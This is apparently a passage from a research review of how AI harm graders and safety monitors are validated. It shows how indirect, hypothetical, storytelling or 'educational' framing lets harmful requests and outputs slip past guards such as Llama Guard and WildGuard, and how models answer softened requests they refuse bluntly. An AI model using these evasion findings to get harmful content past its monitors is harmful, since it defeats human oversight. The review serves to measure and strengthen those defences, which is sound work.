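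This is weaker evidence against spectrum bias than it appears. The interval for the remaining five studies is 33 points wide, so a substantial drop in sensitivity would also fit the data. Unusually healthy controls inflate specificity, but specificity was already too close to 100% to show much of an effect. Dropping the studies with control groups also does not separate severe cases from mild ones.

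Changing the reference standard made a bigger difference. In six studies that used bacterial culture alone to decide who had tuberculosis, Xpert's sensitivity was 94% (88% to 98%). It was 77% in the main analysis, where the reference standards also used evidence such as tissue samples and symptoms. Spinal tuberculosis often involves few bacteria, and culture misses many such cases. Patients with a positive culture therefore probably tend to have more bacteria, which also makes their disease easier for Xpert to detect.

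A reference standard that detects only conspicuous cases can therefore raise measured sensitivity, just as a sample of only conspicuous cases can. Annotators who notice only blatant harm would raise a harm grader's measured sensitivity in this way, even if the outputs they labelled were representative. The spinal tuberculosis figures come from partly different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

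Another pooled analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head*, found the reverse of the expected pattern. It covers AI systems that detect dying bone tissue in hip images. Specificity was 93% (90% to 96%) in eight studies with healthy comparison groups and 96% (94% to 97%) in four studies whose comparison groups had other diseases. Sensitivity was also lower with healthy comparison groups, at 89% rather than 95%. The two sets of studies tested different AI systems, so differences in the systems' quality may hide any effect of the comparison group.

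### "Spectrum effect" or "spectrum bias"?

Researchers disagree about what to call these differences, partly because they disagree about when the differences matter. Like Usher-Smith and colleagues, Mulherin and Miller (2002) prefer "spectrum effect". They argue that variation between groups of patients is not a bias if researchers analyse it properly, for example by reporting sensitivity separately for each group. They also note that splitting a study into groups leaves fewer patients in each, which makes the estimates less precise.

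Elie and Coste keep both terms. Following Goehring and colleagues (2004), they call any variation in sensitivity or specificity a spectrum effect, and reserve "spectrum bias" for variation that also changes the test's likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio measures how far a test result should shift the odds that a person has the disease. There is one for each result:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

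negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

To find the odds of disease after a test, a doctor multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio for the result. In the smear study, the positive likelihood ratio on the routine reading was 12.3 for screened women and 2.3 for referred women. About 5% of the screened women had disease, so a positive smear raised a screened woman's chance of disease to about 41%. A doctor who mistakenly used the ratio for referred women would put that chance at 12%. Elie and Coste count this difference as spectrum bias because it could lead to the wrong clinical decision.

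Age affected the smear test's sensitivity and specificity, but after adjusting for other factors, Elie and Coste found that it had no effect on the likelihood ratios from the routine reading. They therefore classed age as causing a spectrum effect without spectrum bias on that reading.

Unless a test is worthless, its sensitivity cannot change while both likelihood ratios stay exactly the same, because the two ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity. Researchers can therefore find an effect without a bias only if they look at just one of the ratios, or if the changes in the ratios are too small for the study to detect. In the smear study, for example, the unadjusted positive likelihood ratio was 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for older women.

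Doctors can reasonably focus on likelihood ratios, because they need to know what a result means for an individual patient. But someone who uses a harm grader to count failures can get the count wrong even if the positive likelihood ratio stays steady. Suppose two AI systems each produce 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are failures. The second system's failures are subtler, and its harmless outputs also look more innocuous.

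| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Grader's specificity | 91% | 94% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Failures flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 810 | 540 |
| All flagged outputs | 1,710 | 1,140 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are failures | 53% | 53% |

A moderator who reviews the flagged outputs would find the same share of real failures for both systems. But the grader flags a third fewer outputs from the second system, so that system looks safer than it is. The difference shows up in the negative likelihood ratio, which rises from 0.11 to 0.43, but a researcher who looked only at the share of flags that were correct would miss it.

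## What cases are harm graders validated on?

Many validation sets over-represent obvious failures because their builders select clear cases. They may write plainly harmful requests, drop answers that annotators disagree about, or look for harm only among outputs that a grader has already flagged. Each choice has a practical reason, but each can raise a grader's measured sensitivity without improving the grader.

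### Plainly harmful requests

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text-only. Its developers wanted tasks that most reasonable people would not want a public AI system to carry out. They reviewed the candidates several times, removing or rewriting any that people might request for good reasons. For example, encryption code is useful to both security engineers and makers of ransomware, so a request for it is a poor test of whether an AI system refuses what it should.

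This makes sense for a test of refusals, but when researchers validate a grader on the answers, most of the failures are replies to obviously malicious requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that overtly harmful wording is unusually common in both HarmBench and AdvBench, an earlier collection of harmful requests.

Other benchmarks have a similar slant. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested graders in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The general part of the test used 200 pairs of requests and answers drawn at random from each of three established benchmarks. According to its class counts, 251 of the 600 answers were harmful, but only two of those replied to a harmless request. Dangerous medical advice to a patient who asked in good faith would fall into this category.

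The answer to a plainly harmful request may still be subtly harmful, but the request is evidence the grader can use. Tasawong and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on answers with and without the request. When both the request and the answer were harmful, the grader classified the request as harmful but passed the answer in 16% of cases with the request included and 26% without it.

The grader did far worse on pairs in which the answer was harmful but the request was not. It misjudged more than 99% of these pairs, often by passing both the request and the answer. However, annotators had labelled nearly all of these answers "sensitive" rather than harmful, so the figure is weak evidence of how the grader handles clear-cut harm.

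### Cases that annotators agree on

When annotators disagree about an answer, a team may drop it so that the reference standard contains only labels they agree on. Dropping these answers is likely to remove subtle failures in particular, because people can reasonably disagree about harm that depends on context. Tasawong and colleagues found more disagreement about culture-specific content than about generic topics.

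Their data also show how much dropping disputed cases can change a grader's measured sensitivity. They listed things people should not do in each of seven countries and wrote requests for encouragement, instructions or misleading claims about these things. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers. Four annotators then labelled each request and answer as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" meant that the text might upset some people without harming anyone, but any text without a clear majority among the annotators also got this label. For example, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe.

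The main results count sensitive answers as failures, and an appendix gives results without them. The paper reports no sensitivities, but its F1 scores, false alarm rates and class sizes imply the approximate figures below, all for answers in English. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B are general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to act as graders.

| Grader | General failures (251) | Cultural failures, harmful only (about 90) | Cultural failures, harmful or sensitive (about 580) |
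|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87% | 56% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 70% | 45% |

Leaving out the sensitive answers triples Llama Guard 3's measured sensitivity on the cultural set, from 12% to 36%, although its verdicts don't change. The 36% figure is better if sensitive answers aren't harmful, because a grader is then right to pass them. Tasawong and colleagues consider the results without sensitive cases less meaningful, because they see handling such cases as the central challenge of cultural safety. It would be a mistake to validate a grader without disputed cases and then use it to count failures in a target set that includes them.

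All three graders also caught a smaller share of the cultural failures than of the general ones, even with the sensitive answers left out. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the graders' difficulty with the cultural set to its need for knowledge of local norms and taboos. The graders also flagged a smaller share of the harmless cultural answers. Gemma's false alarm rate, for example, was 46% on the general set and about 11% on the cultural one. Both drops would make sense if cultural answers look less harmful to a grader, as in the conspicuousness model.

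Another possible explanation for some of the misses is that the annotators and the graders used different definitions of harm. The annotators of the cultural set also required text to be appropriate to a country's traditions and regulations, while the graders worked from general lists of hazards. Tasawong and colleagues tested whether instructions would help by telling three general-purpose models to consider the norms of the country concerned. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a grader ranks harmful cases above harmless ones on a scale of 0 to 100. For English answers, the instruction added at most 2.8 points, while the average gap between the general and cultural sets was 21 points. A difference in definitions that one sentence could fix is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

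The same measure can exaggerate a loss of sensitivity. For English requests, the average score was about 43 points lower on the more nuanced set of cultural requests than on the set of clearly safe or clearly harmful ones. But the score tends to fall when harmful cases are rarer, and about 22% of the requests in the nuanced set were harmful, compared with half in the clear set. The nuanced set also included sensitive requests that counted as safe, which added false alarms. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 97 to 57, but the share of harmful requests it flagged fell only from about 60% to about 50%.

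### Harms that a grader has already found

Verification bias occurs when a test's result affects whether anyone checks it against the reference standard. In medicine, the reference standard may be a biopsy or surgery, which doctors are reluctant to order after a negative test. Many of the cases the test missed are therefore never counted. Measured sensitivity is usually too high as a result, and measured specificity too low.

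Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, including 100 blatant and 100 subtle failures. A grader flags 90 of the blatant failures and 40 of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 65%. Experts then check every flagged output but only one in ten of the rest. They find all 130 failures that the grader caught and about 7 of the 70 that it missed. If the team divides 130 by 137, it will report 95% sensitivity. If the experts had checked only flagged outputs, the measured sensitivity would have been 100%, no matter how many failures the grader had missed.

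Few teams would report a figure of 100% obtained this way, but the problem is less obvious when a team screens outputs with one grader and uses the confirmed failures to validate a new grader. In the table, the screening grader flags 90 of the blatant failures and 20 of the subtle ones. The new grader catches 90% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones, as in the example above.

| Kind of failure | All failures | Failures that pass the screen | Of these, failures that the new grader flags |
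|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 89 |

The new grader's sensitivity is 81% (89 out of 110) on the screened set and 65% on all 200 failures. The calculation assumes that the two graders' misses are unrelated within each kind of failure. If the graders tend to miss the same failures, the screened figure will be even further above the true one.

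*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a screen of this kind. StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, and only answers scoring above 0.5 were flagged. The researchers used the screen because one of the attacks they studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, most of which fail. Without it, people would have spent most of their time labelling refusals. They labelled 6,642 answers and judged 1,437 of them harmful.

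The same screen made the harmless cases unusually hard, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated each of the 5,205 harmless answers as harmful. The four judges' accuracy was close to chance on these data, but they would probably do better on a sample that included ordinary refusals. The set may therefore overstate the judges' sensitivity and understate their specificity.

Graders appear to share blind spots. On answers that three of the four judges had all misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%, compared with a little over half on the full set. If StrongREJECT shares some of these blind spots, screening with it would remove many of the failures that the other judges also miss.

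The researchers split the results by attack, by the AI system that wrote the answer, by task and by subject, but not by how evident the harm is. People rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only on how fully the AI system had complied with the request. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. Accuracy differs between subjects in their data, which is consistent with this idea but does not establish the reason.

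They also propose making evaluations more reliable by keeping only the 41 of their 100 tasks that the judges handled best, which raised average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. Such a subset may be useful for comparing attacks, since the judge's errors distort the comparison less. But as a validation set, it would overstate the same judges' accuracy on the other 59 tasks.

### Four graders on one set

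A set that is easy for one grader can be hard for another. Gao ran three small general-purpose models on the same 596 answers as the dedicated HarmBench classifier, using a short prompt that asked for a one-word verdict. Human annotators had judged 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. The last column shows the failure rate that each grader would have reported.

| Grader | Failures flagged, of 270 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported failure rate |
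|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 97.4% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 64.8% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 17.4% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 5.9% | 99% | 3% |

The 97.4% therefore describes one grader on one set and should not be applied to a different grader just because both were "validated on HarmBench". It may also overstate the classifier's own performance, because *HarmBench* describes developing the classifier to achieve high accuracy on a hand-labelled validation set.

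Gao did not tune the prompt, and acknowledges that its wording may partly explain the other three models' low sensitivities. Gao asked the models whether the answer actually complied with the request "by providing harmful content". HarmBench's criteria also count a clear attempt as a failure, even if, for instance, the malicious code in the answer would not run. A model that took the prompt literally could pass such an answer and be marked wrong. The results therefore don't show how a larger model with a carefully tested prompt would perform. They also don't show whether the failures each grader missed were blatant or subtle, because Gao does not separate the two.

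Some evaluators combine several graders to reduce misses. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that merges the verdicts of several graders into one. In choosing how to merge them, MLCommons prioritized a low rate of missed violations and consistent results between runs. It keeps the exact rule confidential so that developers cannot use it to obtain a perfect score, but this also prevents outsiders from testing the same combination on their own sets of subtle failures. The combination that misses the fewest violations on one set may not be the best on another, especially if the graders miss the same kinds of violations.

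### One grader on three sets

The HarmBench classifier also shows how much a grader's accuracy can vary between sets. It was 90% accurate on the answers that Gao used. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. For unaltered harmful requests, its accuracy was 58% on answers from Google's Gemma 27B and as low as 45% on answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A third test, *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 3,500 pairs of requests and answers. The requests came from existing safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, and each had four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Two of the harmful answers came from putting the request directly to models without safety training. The other two came from jailbreaks, some of which presented the harmful content as fiction or as an educational warning. The harmless answers included refusals,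 answers to unrelated requests and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide attached.

Human reviewers checked that every harmful answer was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for its purpose. This check makes the reference standard more reliable, but it could also exclude failures that reviewers find hard to recognise.

Yang and colleagues scored each grader from 0 to 1 on whether it ranked all four harmful answers above the harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.436, and the best prompted language model scored 0.750. A version of ROUGE, which simply measures how many words an answer shares with a sample harmful answer, scored highest at 0.823. ROUGE needs such a sample for every request, so its high score does not make it a practical substitute for a live guardrail.

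These scores don't measure sensitivity. The HarmBench classifier's 57.7%, for example, is the share of requests for which it ranked all four harmful answers above a refusal. If it never flagged a refusal, it caught all four harmful answers for those requests and between zero and three for the rest, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 89%.

Yang and colleagues break their results down by type of harmless answer, not by how evident the harm is. Their closest evidence on subtle failures comes from answers that present harmful content as a negative example for educational purposes. Three dedicated graders, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard, often rated these answers as harmless. Llama Guard gave them an average score of 0.082 out of 1, about the same as completely safe answers.

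The educational framing may have made the harm less obvious, but it may also have been unfamiliar to the graders. Yang and colleagues recommend adding more complex jailbreak answers to graders' training data, which would help most if unfamiliarity were the problem. It is also unclear why the HarmBench classifier's accuracy varies between the three sets, because they differ in their sources, their definitions of harm and how researchers selected the answers, as well as in how obvious the failures are. To isolate the effect of obviousness, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and change only how plainly it is worded.

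## Does the same harm go unflagged when it is worded less plainly?

Classifiers of requests flag the same harm less often when it is worded less plainly. Karne put each of 647 harmful requests into indirect, direct and blunt wording, and all seven monitors in the study flagged fewer of the indirect versions than of the blunt ones. The smallest drop was from 76% to 59%, and the largest was from 94% to 15%. Studies of graders that score content mostly suggest the same, but they don't keep the harm fixed while changing how plainly it appears.

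### How Karne reworded the requests

The requests came from three public benchmarks: 286 from StrongREJECT, 193 from Aegis 2.0 and 168 from HarmBench. A language model judged how explicit each original was, kept it as one of the three versions and wrote the other two. The indirect version implies the aim, for example by presenting the request as hypothetical. The direct version states the aim in neutral words, and the blunt version also spells out the malice or the illegality.

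Two language models then scored each version's explicitness from 1 to 10 and checked that it still asked for the same thing. Karne accepted a set of three only if the average score rose by at least two points at each step. Two people checked 100 of the sets without knowing which version was which. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets respectively, but put all three in the intended order in only 38 and 33, mostly because they rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. There is therefore stronger evidence that indirect requests are less explicit than the other two than that direct requests are less explicit than blunt ones.

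The versions differ in more than explicitness. The median length was 46 tokens for indirect requests, 20 for direct ones and 32 for blunt ones. A fictional or hypothetical frame might also affect a monitor by itself. Karne dropped 67 of the original 714 requests, including 29 that the rewriting model refused, most of them about biology. Some requests can't be softened, because the harm is in what they assert rather than in how they are worded.

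### Flag rates at a fixed threshold

Four of the monitors read only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The other three read activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The activations came from Gemma-4-31B-IT, the Google model the monitors were meant to protect. Two of these three monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests.

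Karne set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Karne used the same threshold for all three wordings.

| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | AUROC, indirect | AUROC, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
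| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Very few of the original benchmark requests were worded indirectly. Of the 647, the rewriting model classed 335 as blunt, 298 as direct and 14 as indirect. With that mix, the flag rates in the table would give Llama Guard 3 an overall sensitivity of about 84%, even though it flags 15% of indirect requests.

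The last two columns show the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks requests and does not depend on the threshold.

A high AUROC can therefore hide a large loss of sensitivity. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the means are a distance d apart. Then

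AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate = Φ(d − 2.33).

An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a sensitivity of 83%, and an AUROC of 0.96 to a sensitivity of 56%. A drop of 0.03 in AUROC, which few readers would notice, therefore corresponds to a drop of 27 percentage points in sensitivity. WildGuard's results are close to this calculation. It flagged 88% of direct requests, with an AUROC of 0.99, and 54% of indirect ones, with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC falls so little because it averages sensitivity over every possible false alarm rate, including rates far higher than most operators would accept.

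### Requests that the AI system answers

A missed request does little damage if the AI system refuses it anyway. Karne therefore sampled eight responses from Gemma to each version of every request. Gemma gave the requested help at least once for 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version.

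Those answers might have been harmless replies to milder questions, so Karne had two automated graders compare them with the original request. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people read a sample of 200 answers and judged nearly all of them harmful, which suggests that requiring both graders to agree missed some real harm.

Every column in the next table except the last covers only indirect requests. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests a monitor missed in a wording that Gemma answered.

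| Monitor | Flagged, of 307 requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of 340 requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 requests that softer wording got answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

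Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Sensitivity measured on the whole set includes catches of requests that would have led to no harmful output. Even Llama Guard 3's low sensitivity of 15% therefore overstates its performance on these requests, since the monitor caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

Gemma might answer the milder requests while the monitors flag the more serious ones, which would produce the same pattern even if wording had no effect. To check this, Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text monitors taken together flagged refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Severity could still vary within a category.

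Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests, too few to support much of a conclusion. The main pattern for the text monitors also holds for a second AI system, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 indirect requests and 27 blunt ones. Qwen3-32B refused 470 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer, and the best text monitor missed 195 of them.

Looser thresholds help some monitors much more than others. At a 10% false alarm rate, WildGuard missed 39 of Gemma's 344 requests, while Llama Guard 3 missed 272. The threshold also depends on which harmless requests the developer uses to set it. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the WildChat thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless requests. After Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of that collection, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245.

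### Changing the activations and not the text

Rewording a request changes its vocabulary and length as well as its explicitness. To get closer to the cause, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations instead of the text. Karne calculated the average difference in activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests in the other half, using only requests that Gemma had answered.

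Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26% of these requests. Adding half of the difference raised this to 91%, and adding all of it raised it to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

Karne removed the part of the added difference that lay along the guard's harm direction (the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless text), in case it carried information about harm as well as bluntness. The rest still raised the flag rate to 85%. A difference calculated from 450 harmless requests, rewritten at the same three levels, raised it to 96%, so blunt phrasing learned from harmless text was nearly enough to turn a pass into a flag. The experiment covers one guard and one way of altering it, and information about harm may also be stored outside the harm direction.

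Gemma's activations help explain why the monitors that read them did no better than the text monitors. Karne used the direction that Latent Guard relies on to measure how harmful each request looked inside Gemma. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered once they were worded more softly, this measure averaged 3.8 standard deviations lower for the answered version than for the blunt one. Softer wording therefore lowers Latent Guard's score on the requests that Gemma is most likely to answer.

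Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, which tested 15 models and 38 methods of reading harm from activations. The test requests had surface rewording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style additions, so they varied in more than explicitness. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard. Readings taken just before the model began its reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals at the same false alarm rate. But this gain tracked the model's decision to refuse, so such a monitor offers the least protection on requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

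### Combining monitors

Operators often run several monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. When a flag from either monitor counted, the best pair in Karne's data missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. However, the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. At that false alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so the second monitor added very little.

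When Karne held each pair of monitors to a 1% false alarm rate, no pair that worked this way beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests. Averaging the two monitors' scores let one of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor, and that pair missed 133 requests. In 15 of the pairs, the two monitors missed the same request more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

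### Retraining on matched rewordings

Retraining worked better. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that Qwen3Guard flagged 1% of the WildChat requests.

| Training data | Sensitivity, indirect requests that Gemma answered | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless requests with alarming words | Average sensitivity, 24 other test sets |
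|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| As above, plus reworded harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

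Retraining the guard on harmful rewordings alone raised sensitivity to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests because it treated indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced that to 1.1% and lowered sensitivity to 89%. After retraining, the guard also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that use words such as "kill" in an innocent sense, up from 0.4%. The last version in the table halved the 9.4% figure, though its average sensitivity on the other test sets was slightly lower.

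A more obvious remedy for false alarms is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of these to the training data. When the harmful training requests appeared only in their original wording, sensitivity on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. The added requests were mostly indirect and all labelled harmless, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harmlessness. When both the harmful and harmless requests appeared in all three wordings, sensitivity held at 91%, but the gain on the 24 other test sets disappeared.

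The retrained guard ranks requests better rather than just flagging more of them, since the original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the indirect requests even at a 10% false alarm rate. But the 89% probably overstates what an operator could expect, because the same rewriting process produced both the training and the test requests. The rise from 44% to 55% on the other test sets is a better guide. Results for Llama Guard 3 were similar, but with a larger rise in false alarms. Its sensitivity rose from 5% to 90%, while its false alarm rate on harmless requests with alarming words rose from 1.6% to 30%, or to 13% with the extra measures in the table's last row.

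### Robots, paraphrases and other languages

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, used the same three-level design for instructions to household robots. The robot's task, such as moving an object in a simulated kitchen, stayed the same, and only the stated reason for it changed. Depending on the level, the reason implied harm, stated the harm as a fact or gave harm as the goal. The better of the two robot models completed at least 95% of its runs at every level, so any protection had to come from the monitors.

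Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged between 92% and 98% of the 51 blunt instructions, but at most 6% of the ones that implied harm. The policy-reasoning monitor gpt-oss-safeguard varied least with wording in the earlier study of chat requests, but here it flagged 76% to 88% of the blunt instructions, depending on its policy, and at most 2% of the ones that implied harm.

Karne and Balaji report that human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied harm, and they take this as evidence that the instructions weren't too ambiguous for a monitor to flag. But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the harmless controls, while the monitors flagged none of them, so the annotators were applying a looser threshold. When WildGuard's threshold was loose enough to flag 5 of the 51 controls, also about 10%, only 13% of the robot's implied-harm runs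 finished without a flag. WildGuard therefore did about as well as the annotators at a similar false alarm rate, which means its problem was mostly where the threshold was set. Llama Guard 3 still missed 62% of the runs at its loosest setting, because its scores don't separate harmful instructions from harmless ones well.

Rewording that leaves the meaning equally plain has much less effect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents on English instructions that were given typing errors, rewritten in four styles or paraphrased by a person. Only one guard lost any sensitivity, and it lost 1.3 percentage points. This supports the view that explicitness matters more than word choice.

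The same guards changed their verdicts more when the instructions were in another language. That matters because Karne used only single-message requests in English. The direction of any difference is hard to predict. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI systems themselves refuse harmful requests, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

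### Graders that score the content itself

An indirect request may get an openly harmful answer, which a harm grader could catch even if a request monitor missed the request. The drop from 94% to 15% therefore doesn't directly apply to output graders.

The closest equivalent for outputs is the restyling experiment by Eiras and colleagues. Retelling answers in a storytelling style raised the share of harms missed by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.12 for WildGuard, but barely changed human judgements. For Llama Guard, it mainly raised the false alarm rate, by 0.06. Bullet points slightly improved every grader's accuracy. A story may make harm less plain, but the researchers varied style and did not measure explicitness.

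*Style Over Substance* (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 answers without changing the answers themselves. Most of the eight graders barely changed their verdicts. One framing led Llama Guard 4 to pass 12.3% of the harmful answers but did not affect gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Because the harmful passage remained fully visible, this experiment is more a test of whether surrounding text can change a grader's verdict than of whether the grader can recognise subtle harm.

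In dialogue, harm often depends on what someone said earlier. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, caught 60.1% of abuse in general but 25.3% of identity-related abuse that depended on previous messages. Newer graders also struggle with implicit harm in dialogue. *AERIC* (2026) reports AUROC scores for three of them on two collections, DiaSafety and Harmful Advice: 0.69 and 0.68 for WildGuard, 0.68 and 0.82 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and 0.49 and 0.37 for ShieldGemma. On Harmful Advice, ShieldGemma ranked harmful responses below harmless ones more often than not.

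These figures are well below WildGuard's 0.96 on indirect requests, but part of the gap probably comes from the harmless cases. Harmful requests are easier to tell from ordinary chat requests than harmful advice is from harmless advice. *AERIC* doesn't report sensitivity at a fixed threshold or include blunt versions of the same responses, so it can't show how much sensitivity the graders lose because the harm is implicit.

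In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each joke in a set labelled by seven annotators was harmful. They measured sensitivity separately for implicit and explicit harm.

| Model and material | Implicit harm caught | Explicit harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, English text | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, English images | 50% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Pro, videos | 61% | 74% |
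| Gemini 2.5 Pro, videos | 67% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English text | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, videos | 42% | 37% |

The gap in sensitivity between explicit and implicit jokes ranges from 39 points for GPT-5.2 on images to a small reversal for two of the models. Of the harmful jokes in the English images, 1,154 were implicit and 261 explicit, so GPT-5.2's overall sensitivity was about 57%. If those counts had been swapped, it would have been about 81%. For English text, changing the mix would have made little difference.

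However, the implicit and explicit jokes are different jokes, so they may also differ in subject and severity. Sharshar and colleagues also defined harm broadly, including sensitive themes that could cause discomfort. A model that did not flag a mild joke may have been applying a narrower definition, which would affect implicit jokes most. All the models in the table now have successors, which may do better.

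*Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in short videos. One category in its dataset covers videos that subtly promote harmful values, for example through the way they tell a story. The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL correctly labelled 27 of the 172 test videos in this category (16%). Its F1 score was 25 out of 100 for this category and 69 for violence, pornography and terror. The models had to choose among five categories, so some of the 145 missed videos may have received a different harmful label. But annotators had removed some videos for being too explicit, which probably narrowed the gap by making the violent and pornographic videos harder to recognise than usual.

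Part of the loss was avoidable. Li and colleagues gave the same model descriptions of the speaker's tone and the background sounds, and had it first choose a likely category, then check the video against that category's criteria in a second round. It then labelled 73 of the 172 videos correctly (42%), while the number of videos wrongly placed in the category rose only from 16 to 19.

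## Are severe or novel failures missed more often?

Graders do not generally miss severe failures more often. In the comparison by severity described below, they caught far more of the severe failures than of the mild ones. The evidence that graders miss novel failures more often is stronger, though the most thorough study examined faulty code rather than harmful outputs.

### Subtle, severe and novel

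A failure is subtle if its harm is hard to see, severe if it does a lot of damage, and novel if it is unlike the cases in the validation set. For example, an open call for a massacre is severe but not subtle, while a sly remark about someone's accent is subtle but less severe. A new kind of scam is novel even if any reader would recognise it as one.

In the conspicuousness model, the chance that a grader flags an output depends only on how harmful the output looks to it. Severity therefore affects sensitivity only if severe failures tend to look more harmful, or less harmful, than mild ones. Novelty affects sensitivity if the grader doesn't respond to whatever makes a new kind of failure harmful.

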